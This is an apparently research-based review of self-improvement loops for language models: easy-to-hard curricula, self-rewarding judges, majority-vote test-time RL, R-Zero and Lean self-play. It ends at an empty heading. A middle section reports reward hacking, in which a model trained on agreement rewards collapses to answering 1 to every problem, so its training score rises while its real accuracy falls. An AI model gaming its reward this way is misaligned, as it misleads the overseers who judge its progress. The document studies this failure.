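Joining the answers fails if a carry crosses the boundary between the blocks. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the joined label is 33105 instead of 3405. In the main experiment, this made 61% of the labels wrong in the first round and 83% in the last, although the model had solved nearly all the blocks. The resulting model averaged 33.5% on sums of 8 to 23 digits. Discarding the problems with such carries raised the average to 93.7%. The model could then solve sums with carries across the boundary too, perhaps because it had learned to carry within the blocks.

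Errors compound when short answers are joined into longer training labels. In a navigation task, Shin and colleagues joined routes through single rooms into longer routes. One set of starting models got 21.4% of the single-room routes wrong. If the errors were independent, 1 − 0.786², or 38.2%, of the two-room labels would be wrong, and the measured rate was 38.1%. By the last round, 77% of the 13-room labels from these models were wrong. For the best starting models, which got 0.6% of single-room routes wrong, the rate was 4.7%. Joining therefore works well only if the short answers are very accurate.

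The method also worked on a more practical task, where a two-billion-parameter model wrote chains of text-processing commands. In the first round, 91% of the joined labels were right, compared with 8% when the model answered the whole problem directly. By the third round, when the chains had four commands, only 70% of the joined labels were right. The final model still scored between 83% and 94% on test chains of two to six commands.

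Most of this improvement came from the model learning to solve whole problems that it could already solve in pieces. The starting model averaged 94.9% when the researchers split the test problems into single commands and joined its answers, while the final model averaged 88.1% on the unsplit problems. On addition, however, the final model without help did much better than the starting model with the same kind of help, because it could also handle the carries that break the rule for joining answers.

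### How fast difficulty can rise

A loop that raises difficulty has to stay within the range where the model's answers are still mostly right, which Lee and colleagues call the safe range. For multiplication, this range was narrow at first. Going straight from 5-by-5-digit to 6-by-6-digit problems gave poor results, so they lengthened one factor at a time, by one digit per round.

In copying and reverse addition, the safe range (the number of extra lengths the model could handle with over 99% accuracy) grew roughly in line with the number of training rounds. A schedule can therefore take larger steps in later rounds. If the model could always manage numbers 10% longer than those it had trained on, going from 16 digits to 100 would take about 20 rounds, instead of 84 at one digit per round.

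Lee and colleagues tried a faster schedule in which each round used every difficulty level where the model scored over 99%. With this schedule, the model reached 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. To find those levels, they measured the model's accuracy on test problems with known answers. They used the answers only to choose the next problems, not to label them, but the result still doesn't show that a loop can set its own pace. They acknowledge that a practical version would need another way to estimate what the model can handle. Larger models already trained on text also progressed faster. Llama models with one and three billion parameters handled longer reverse-addition problems after fewer rounds than the 14-million-parameter model did.

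Difficulty still matters when a reliable check removes every wrong answer. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse this case. Suppose that a model solves a share *x* of *n* problems. About *nx* answers pass the check, and the error from learning on a limited sample shrinks with the square root of its size. With the smaller terms left out, their guarantee for the next round is

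accuracy ≥ 1 − *A*/√(*nx*)

where *A* is a constant. Better models get more answers through the check, which gives the next round more to learn from. If *A*/√*n* is 0.3, a model that starts at 30% has guaranteed accuracies of 45%, 55% and 60% in the next three rounds, and the guarantee levels off at 62%. Below a starting accuracy of about 12%, it gets worse instead of better. With four times as many problems, it levels off at 84% and the minimum start falls to about 2%. These are lower bounds rather than forecasts, but they show how a loop with a perfect filter could still level off.

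The accompanying experiments broadly fit this picture. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 3.0% to 2.7% over three rounds. On an easier set of math problems, a three-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 37.0% to 54.4%, while a Qwen model that already scored 97.9% slipped to 96.7%. Results also depended on the number of problems per round. Qwen3-8B improved from 27.5% to 30.7% on GSM8K with 2,400 problems, but fell to 23.5% with 600.

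They also compared training on the same mixture of easy, medium and hard problems in every round with training on one difficulty level per round, and tested schedules in between. Across ten types of mathematics problem, the strict sequence was best for only one and did worse than the constant mixture for four. For most types, the best schedule moved towards harder problems but kept some of every level in each round. The researchers left out types for which the schedule made little difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller than in these results.

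Training on easier problems first can also help when there is no reliable way to check the answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports 44.8% accuracy on logic puzzles when easier puzzles came first, 41.2% when the order was random and 31.0% before training. The easy-first order helped similarly when all the labels were correct, so the benefit does not come only from keeping errors out of the labels.

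### What people supplied

In the loop of Lee and colleagues, people supplied the program that wrote the problems, correct answers to between two and five million easy ones, and the difficulty scale. Supplying a scale is trivial for addition, since a program can count digits and produce any number of 70-digit sums. Lee and colleagues note that difficulty is much harder to define in mathematics more generally or in ordinary language. Without a scale, a loop cannot be given problems chosen to be one step harder than the last.

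People also chose the filters, using what they knew about the tasks. Length filtering relies on harder problems having longer answers, and voting relies on each problem having one right answer. SECToR's second check uses the fact that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. The joined labels depend on a person knowing how to split a problem and when the pieces no longer fit together. When the model also writes the problems, the loop needs filters for faulty questions as well as wrong answers.

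The format of the answers was another human choice. When the model had to write a product directly, without partial products, it generalised so poorly to longer numbers that the loop could not start. The researchers also set the pace, using the one-step schedule, the faster schedule based on test scores and, in SECToR, the accuracy required before moving on to longer numbers. Zhang and Parkes call this support scaffolding. It does none of the addition, but the model did not build it and could not change it.

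## What happens when a model supplies its own reward

The filters for addition and mazes relied on what people knew about those tasks, such as how long a right answer should be. Nobody can write such a filter for a request to explain a poem, and even in mathematics someone has to supply the correct answers. Some loops therefore take their problems from people but let the model grade its own work. The model can read each answer and score it. It can also answer the same problem many times and score each answer by whether it agrees with the rest, which is called a self-consistency reward.

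### A model that marks its own answers

Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama 2 70B to judge answers by fine-tuning it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of marking, chosen so that the marks agreed with people's rankings. They then trained the model on pairs of its own best- and worst-marked answers using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. They count the initial fine-tuning on human data as round one, so the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doubled after just two rounds of self-marking.

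The loop improved the model's judging less than the human examples had. Given two answers that people had ranked, the model agreed with the ranking 65.1% of the time without the marking examples and 78.7% with them. Two rounds of self-marking raised this to 81.7%. The model's answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate, since judges tend to prefer longer answers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

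Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, expected such a loop to level off unless the judge improved too. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a third role as meta-judge, choosing the better of two of its own judgements of the same answer. Training on these choices was supposed to improve the judge without further human data. To keep answers from getting longer, they used the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred example and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. The table shows the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Both loops used the length control during training.

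| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47 | 25.47 |
| 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 |
| 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 |
| 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 |
| 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 |

By round four, self-rewarding had nearly levelled off, while meta-rewarding still gained four points. A better judge may not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the meta-judge soon became biased towards high marks. It chose the judgement with the higher mark 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. The judge's average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. By round four, when each loop's judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with the two judges almost equally often (64.5% and 64.4%). On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult requests, meta-rewarding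 scored 29.1% and self-rewarding 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

Later work changed how models grade their own answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge a solution step by step. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding works better when a model's different ways of grading itself are made to agree. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a form of sharpening in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to the answer. Rewarding agreement among a model's answers has much the same effect, because the answer that wins the vote is usually the model's most probable one.

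### Early gains from rewarding agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on test questions without showing it the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question from the model and used the majority vote as the pseudo-label. They trained the model with GRPO on 32 of those answers, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. When a question came up again, they recomputed its pseudo-label from the updated model's answers.

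This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. On 500 problems from MATH, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, and training on the true answers to the same problems did only slightly better. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority votes, which is surprising because a model that only learned to repeat those votes could at best match them. Part of the extra gain probably came from the form of the answers. Before training, a smaller model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH problems and 22.3% on the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them, with answers about a quarter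 as long.

Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct scores. Suppose the right answer is 13 and eight attempts give 11, 11, 9, 15, 7, 21, 3 and 17. The vote picks 11, which is wrong, but the other six answers are also wrong and correctly score 0. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right at the start, yet 92% of the scores were. The 92% makes the scores look better than they are, because whenever the label is wrong, every answer that scores 1 is also wrong.

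A better explanation is that what a model learns from one problem affects its answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate that in a typical batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest comes from the other problems. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions and their effects largely cancel out.

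Wilson and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between the average update from faulty scores and the average update from true ones. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Flipping up to 30% of the scores at random left the cosine at about 1. When they flipped 20% by a shared rule, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was −0.13, so training would have made the model worse. When the scores came from majority votes, the cosine was indistinguishable from 1 in all five models.

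True labels still gave better results. After 20 training steps (updates on one batch of problems each), the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's single answers had risen by 23.7 percentage points with voting and by 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of its majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes brought the model's single answers closer to its majority answers, but it improved the majority answers, which supply the next labels, much less.

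### How the reward rises while accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a similar loop for longer and on larger training sets. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and each answer scored 1 if it matched the majority answer to its problem. They tested the model on competition problems outside the training set. When the training problems came from MATH or earlier AIME competitions, training on majority votes matched the best results from training on true labels.

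On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached with true labels, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with some meaningless text. One whole response was "espionage" and a boxed 1. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

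The collapse is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The average score on a problem is the share of answers that match the most frequent one, so it is highest when all the answers are the same, even if that answer is wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer is often wrong on hard problems.

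In the juggling problem, suppose the model gives the wrong answer 11 on 40% of attempts, the right answer 13 on 35%, and other answers on 25%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a full update on the majority reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor, which depends on the penalty for drifting from the previous model. With a factor of two, the shares change as follows.

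| Updates | Answer 11 (also the average score) | Answer 13 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% |

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof. This alone would only cap the model's accuracy, as a fixed judge does. The cap here is the share of problems on which the majority answer is right.

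The model collapses to a single answer because it can also reach full agreement by ignoring the question. If it answers 1 to everything, its answers to each problem always agree, so it gets the full score every time. On hard problems, this may be easier to learn than solving each problem consistently. With true labels, the same habit would be rewarded only on the few problems whose answer is 1.

The voting rule suggests a likely explanation for how the number 1 became the dominant answer, though Shafayat and colleagues do not trace this. When a model's answers to a hard problem are widely scattered, a common small number can win the vote with only a few answers out of 32. Training then makes that number slightly more likely on other problems, so it wins more votes there too. Wilson and colleagues found that errors stop cancelling out when they all push the model in the same direction, as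 these wrong labels do. In the DAPO run, the training score jumped just as accuracy on the test problems fell, so anyone watching only the training score would have mistaken the collapse for a sudden improvement.

### What a model's starting confidence predicts

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO dataset with five rewards based on agreement or confidence, tuning the settings for each reward separately. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to decline, but even the most stable combination of settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

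Their explanation is that all these rewards lead to sharpening. In one experiment, they used an uncertainty-based reward to train the model on 25 problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, the model only became more certain of its original answer, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Success therefore depends largely on whether a model's confident answers tend to be right before training.

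This suggests using the collapse to compare models. He and colleagues counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the scores matched the true ones. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and the test used less than a fifth as much computation as that training. Seven models is a small sample, however, and with the fastest settings, three collapsed within 22 steps while the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect a difference between these two groups. The definition of a collapse also requires true answers, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing none.

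Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that the starting model matters. Qwen models learned from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, where they had strong pretraining, while Llama models did not. The best predictor of success was whether a model's written steps supported its final answer before training. The variety of its answers did not predict success by itself. A small Llama model that had failed could learn from such rewards after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, but that reasoning was new data from outside the loop. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal account yet existed of when a model's votes are reliable.

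### Which remedies only delay the collapse

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used them to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so even this small set was a good guide. Stopping there saves the best version of the model, but the loop cannot improve beyond that peak.

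Another remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels throughout training. The model can then no longer raise its score by changing the vote. If it answers 1 to every problem, for example, it gets no reward on a problem labelled 7. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, training with fixed labels remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes. Fixed labels remove the cause of the collapse, but they still limit how much the model can improve, since labels that were wrong at the start stay wrong. Wilson and colleagues found another possible drawback, which is that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but moved the later model much less in the direction that true labels would have.

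Easier problems gave the best results. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, judging difficulty either by true accuracy or by the size of the majority, which needs no answer key. The model went through these problems three times without collapsing and performed about as well as it did when trained on all of DAPO with true labels. But the score quickly levelled off at around 0.9, which left the model with little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues say the model could still collapse with more training.

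Very small training sets seem to be stable for a similar reason. He et al. saw no collapse within 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, but always saw reward hacking with 512 or more. GRPO doesn't update the model on a problem once all the answers agree, so training on a small set soon stops changing the model. This makes training on a short test fairly safe, but it doesn't let the model keep improving.

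Other methods make the vote harder to win. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes votes on reworded versions of each question, and its accuracy stayed stable in runs where ordinary voting declined sharply. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only if the majority is strong enough. Both can remove answers that win by chance, but a model that always answers 1 would still pass, since its answers all agree however the question is worded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a software tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer because the check does not depend on agreement.

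A model's own check can also work if it tests something specific. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge whether its own expression reached the target. Countdown suits this method because its answers are much easier to check than to find. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its judge, but then recovered while true accuracy kept rising. A model already trained as an assistant improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the corresponding base model improved with only one of them.

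## Why answers get less reliable when a model writes its own problems

Majority voting was safest on problems the model already found fairly easy, and people had written those problems. When the model writes the problems too, the loop controls how hard they are. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built such a loop for mathematics with no outside problems, answers or checking programs. The model improved for three rounds and then declined, while the labels it trained on became steadily less accurate.

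### The R-Zero loop

The loop starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn with GRPO. Each round has four steps.

1. The proposer writes competition-style problems, the solver answers each one ten times, and five training steps make the proposer more likely to write problems that earn a high reward.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 candidate problems. The solver answers each of them ten times, and a majority vote sets the pseudo-label.
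3. The filter keeps a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the problems that remain, with the pseudo-labels as its answer key.

The proposer's reward for a problem is

reward = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that match its majority answer. Five matching answers out of ten earn the full reward of 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing. A penalty for repetition then groups the problems in a batch by similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch. If a twentieth of the batch consists of near-copies of one problem, each copy loses 0.05.

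The reward peaks at one half because the solver's scores vary most when half its answers are right. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the amount a solver can still learn from a problem is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. This product is also largest when *p* is one half, but in R-Zero *p* is the rate of agreement with the majority answer, which may be wrong.

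### Rewarding split votes

Suppose five of the ten answers to one problem are right and the other five are all different. On a second problem, five answers share the same mistake and four are right. Both problems earn the full reward and pass the filter, but the second trains the solver on a wrong answer. A third problem, on which all ten answers agree, earns no reward and the filter removes it, although its label is the most likely of the three to be right.

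The loop therefore favors problems on which the vote is split, which is when the vote is least reliable. It can't keep only the problems with unanimous votes, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers agree. Training the proposer to write problems that split the vote also improves the solver. A four-billion-parameter solver averaged about 45 on seven mathematics benchmarks when an untrained proposer wrote its problems and about 49 when a trained one did. For an eight-billion-parameter solver, the difference was 1.6 points.

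Removing the filter lowered the smaller solver's average score from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. Removing the repetition penalty instead lowered the mathematics average further, to 45.76, but the general reasoning average less, to 28.73.

Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also improves the quality of the problems, since very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues, who later ran R-Zero for ten rounds, found the opposite. When they had GPT-5.6-Sol judge samples of the fifth-round problems, it rated 39.5% valid before filtering and only 27.64% afterwards. This is probably because sound problems that the solver can handle often get eight or more matching answers and are removed, while problems with a missing condition keep getting mixed answers and stay in. A proposer can therefore earn a high reward for faulty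 problems. The filter may still be useful, because the easy problems it removes would have taught the solver little.

One solver's uncertainty is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a problem may be easy only for that model. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) added a Llama model as a second kind of solver and gave the proposer an extra reward when the solvers' majority answers differed. Such disagreement can identify a hard problem, but it doesn't show which model is right. Their solver scored 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's first-round solver on three competition-level tests and 0.60 points lower on GSM8K. The proposer also had one more round of training, which may explain part of the gain, and they did not test longer runs.

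### Three rounds of gains, then a decline

Huang and colleagues ran four rounds with Qwen3 base models of three sizes. The table shows the average score on the seven mathematics benchmarks after 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 steps of solver training.

| Model size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
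| 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The headline gain of 6.49 points is the increase from 42.58 to 49.07 in the bottom row. The paper's main results table lists 49.93 for the same model, and the discrepancy comes from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which gave the 4B model 5.48 of its 6.49 points. The next two rounds together added about one point. The smallest model peaked in round one and the 1.7B model in round two, though by only 0.01 points. All three models were still well above their starting scores after round four.

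The size of the first-round gain depends partly on how the untrained model is graded. In the ten-round rerun by Li and colleagues, R-Zero peaked at almost the same score as in the original paper, but the untrained model started higher, so the whole gain was only 2.93 points. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the untrained model scored 38.24 in the original paper and 51.84 in the rerun. The two teams used different models to judge whether answers were equivalent, so some of the original gain may have come from the solver learning to write answers in a form the original judge accepted.

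### Harder problems and worse labels

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels for 200 filtered problems from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The pseudo-labels were 79% accurate in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three.

The solver improved over three rounds of training, with its accuracy on the round-three problems rising from 44.0% before any training to 50.5% afterward. But the problems got harder more quickly than the solver improved. The solver from round one answered 59.0% of the round-one problems correctly, but only 47.0% of the round-three problems.

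Voting also became less useful. The untrained solver, which labelled the first batch, got 48.0% of those problems right when it answered alone, and voting added 31 percentage points. The solver that labelled the third batch got 45.0% right alone, and voting added only 18 points. This would happen if the later solver repeated the same wrong answers more often, because a common mistake can win the vote.

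A second check, with Gemini as the reference, gave lower figures and covered a fourth round, in which only 42.2% of the 4B model's labels were right. When one model served as both proposer and solver, label accuracy started lower, at 63.4%, and fell to 33.8% by round four. That model's benchmark score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote.

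In *AERO*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar fall in a different loop and tried another way of labelling. One model writes 1,000 problems per round in mathematics, physics and related fields, and answers each 16 times. A filter then keeps the problems whose answers have an entropy between 0.3 and 0.7. Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread, from 0 if they all agree to 1 if they are all different. An even split between two answers scores only 0.25, so the filter discards the problem as already mastered. A split of eight, four and four scores 0.375 and passes. Every problem kept therefore has at least three different answers.

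AERO then tests the two most frequent answers separately. In each test, the model gets a solution that reached that answer, along with a warning that it is probably wrong, and solves the problem again. If the two new solutions reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the loop discards the problem. Suppose the two leading answers are 11 and 13, and 13 is right. The problem gets the correct label only if the model answers 13 both after seeing the solution for 11 and after being warned that the solution for 13 is probably wrong.

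The table compares label accuracy, in per cent, for R-Zero's 4B solver and for AERO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reference answers for AERO came from another model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Round | R-Zero vote, checked by GPT-4o | R-Zero vote, checked by Gemini | AERO, majority vote | AERO, correction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 64.5 |
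| 4 | – | 42.2 | 43.3 | 61.0 |
| 5 | – | – | 35.1 | 50.9 |

No reference in the table is fully reliable. The gap between the two R-Zero columns grows from 8 to about 14 points, as we would expect if more of the later problems were unclear. Li and colleagues did find that the share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. A problem with no correct answer can't have a correct label, so some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from the drop in valid problems.

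AERO's correction test did better than voting in every round, but half its labels were wrong by round five. Part of its advantage may come from discarding problems on which the two new solutions disagree, since these are probably the harder ones. The test still helped the solver, raising the 7B model's best average over nine benchmarks from 45.7 before training to 48.5, compared with 46.9 with voting. Gains tended to level off by the fifth round, most clearly in a 3B model, and Gao and colleagues list falling label accuracy as one reason.

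*Tempo-Zero* (2026), a loop for questions about videos, computes its reference answers with a program, which makes them more dependable. Majority voting over eight answers would have mislabeled 52.5% of 7,420 questions. On 26.3% of the questions, at least one answer was right but lost the vote. On another 14.8%, all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option. A filter like R-Zero's would remove the unanimous mistakes but keep many of the questions on which the right answer narrowly lost.

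### Whether wrong labels explain the decline

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. Label accuracy fell at nearly the same rate in all three of their models, but the models peaked in different rounds. The 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4B model didn't decline until its label accuracy fell to 48.8%. They suggest that the decline may owe more to a form of model collapse, in which a model trained only on its own output loses variety and exaggerates its biases.

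This comparison seems to overstate the difference between the models. In the paper's main analysis, "step 15" marks the problems used for training up to that step. If the same is true here, the 0.6B model gained more than ten points from labels that were 70.6% right, and declined only after training on the next batch, which was 53.4% right. In that case, the 4B model improved after training on labels that were 48.8% right and declined after training on labels that were 42.2% right. No single threshold fits both models even then, but the gap is much narrower, and the small model's first drop was only 0.24 points.

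Wrong labels also remain a possible cause despite the lack of a common threshold, because models differ in how many wrong labels it takes to harm their training. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is close to what happens when the correct answer loses a majority vote. Replacing up to 30% of the answers did little harm in most cases. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even at 70%, while Llama models did worse from 50% onwards. Qwen models also did worse from 50% onwards on graph problems. By this measure, R-Zero's first-round labels were fairly safe, but its later labels had error rates at which the outcome depends on the model.

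In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, five newer training algorithms did no better than GRPO when half the data was noisy. On AIME problems, training with noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data was still improving. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) attributes such conflicting results to different kinds of noise, with random errors doing less damage than wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. That distinction can't fully explain the conflict, since the Qwen models tested by Rahman and colleagues withstood many wrong labels that followed their own mistakes. But those experiments used a fixed set of problems. When the model also writes the problems, mistakes affect what it writes next, and *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports a collapse at 40% noise, even though the verifier was still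 better than chance.

Faulty problems account for part of the damage. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 of R-Zero's problems, 507 of which were invalid, then repeated the training with those 507 repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model started at 46.17 and scored 46.54 after training on the original set and 49.91 after training on the repaired set. Repairing a problem also gives the model a right answer to learn, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a faulty question from that of a wrong label.

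Valid problems can also get wrong labels. By round ten, 49.0% of R-Zero's problems were valid, but the solver's majority answer was right on only 2.06% of the valid ones the researchers could check.

AERO was one of two loops that delayed the decline without any outside source of correct answers during the rounds. It combined the current round's examples of problem writing with the previous round's answers and corrections. When all the examples came from the same round, the 7B model's mathematics score fell below its starting level by the last rounds. Gao and colleagues explain that the solver had already mastered the new problems by the time it trained on them. On this account, the score fell because the problems were too easy, not because they were wrongly labelled.

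*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) changes how the loop detects repetition. R-Zero compares only the wording of problems within one batch. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles share few words, but they need the same equations. R-Diverse has a separate coding model write a short program that solves each problem, and penalises the proposer if the program resembles others from the same batch or any earlier round. The solver also draws 30% of its training problems from earlier rounds.

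With these changes, the 4B model's average score rose in every round, from 42.58 to 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five. In the same paper's rerun of R-Zero, the score fell from 49.1 in round three to 42.9 in round five, almost back to where it began. GPT-4o classified 84% of R-Zero's later problems as repeats of earlier ones, compared with 53% for R-Diverse. R-Diverse still took its labels from majority votes, and its problems still became harder, so falling label accuracy alone was not enough to cause a decline within five rounds.

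The advantage may be smaller than these scores suggest. In the original experiments, R-Diverse's best score was 3.52 points above R-Zero's. When *Questioning the Questions* rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description, the difference was only 0.72 points (49.82 against 49.10). Five rounds is also a short test, and R-Diverse depends on two outside models to compare the problems.

The ten-round version of R-Zero with checks for validity and repetition is better evidence that a loop can work despite many wrong labels. In round ten, its majority answer was right on 54.69% of the valid problems, yet it had the run's highest benchmark score. The same loop collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, while removing the repetition check led to a gentler decline that stayed above the base model.

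Repetition wastes training and probably also makes wrong labels more harmful. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of R-Zero's fifth-round training problems. If the solver has a mistaken method for one of those types, the same error appears in a large share of the labels. Unlike scattered errors, these are unlikely to cancel out across problems.

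## How the problem writer learns to produce useless problems

R-Zero's pseudo-labels were unreliable in later rounds, so it is hard to tell how much else was wrong with the problems. Formal mathematics avoids this difficulty. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, theorems and proofs are code, and a program checks every step. This keeps wrong proofs out of the training data without a majority vote. Loops built on Lean still stall, because a theorem can be true, provable and fairly hard but teach the solver nothing useful.

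These loops need a proposer because training on a fixed list of theorems eventually yields too few new proofs to learn from. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a model that had proved about 11% of a large collection of statements. Only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts at the rest were correct. When a proposer wrote variations on theorems the model had already proved, the model proved at least 47% of the variations. The loop eventually proved 28.5% of the collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method.

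Dong and Ma had to design safeguards by hand to keep the proposer from writing useless problems. One filter discarded the 20% of its theorems whose proofs were shortest relative to their statements, because a short proof of a long statement suggests that the statement is needlessly complicated. They also weighted the proposer's training data towards the unproved statements in the original collection, because a proposer rewarded for each problem separately could end up writing only one kind of problem.

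### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a loop of this kind for much longer and replaced the hand-built filters with a model's judgement. The goal of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, serves as the solver, the proposer and a third role, the guide. Each round has four steps.

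1. For every target the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, except those of problems it solved more than half the time. The proposer trains on its reward, and the guide stays fixed.

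The proposer's reward is a product:

reward = difficulty × guide score

Difficulty is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the eight attempts that succeed. It is set to zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the round. The guide score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The guide scores relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises it doesn't need. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole guide score zero, so the theorem earns nothing, however well its difficulty suits the solver. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. The reward is then 0.75 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 4.5, out of a possible 7.

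### Estimating the ceiling

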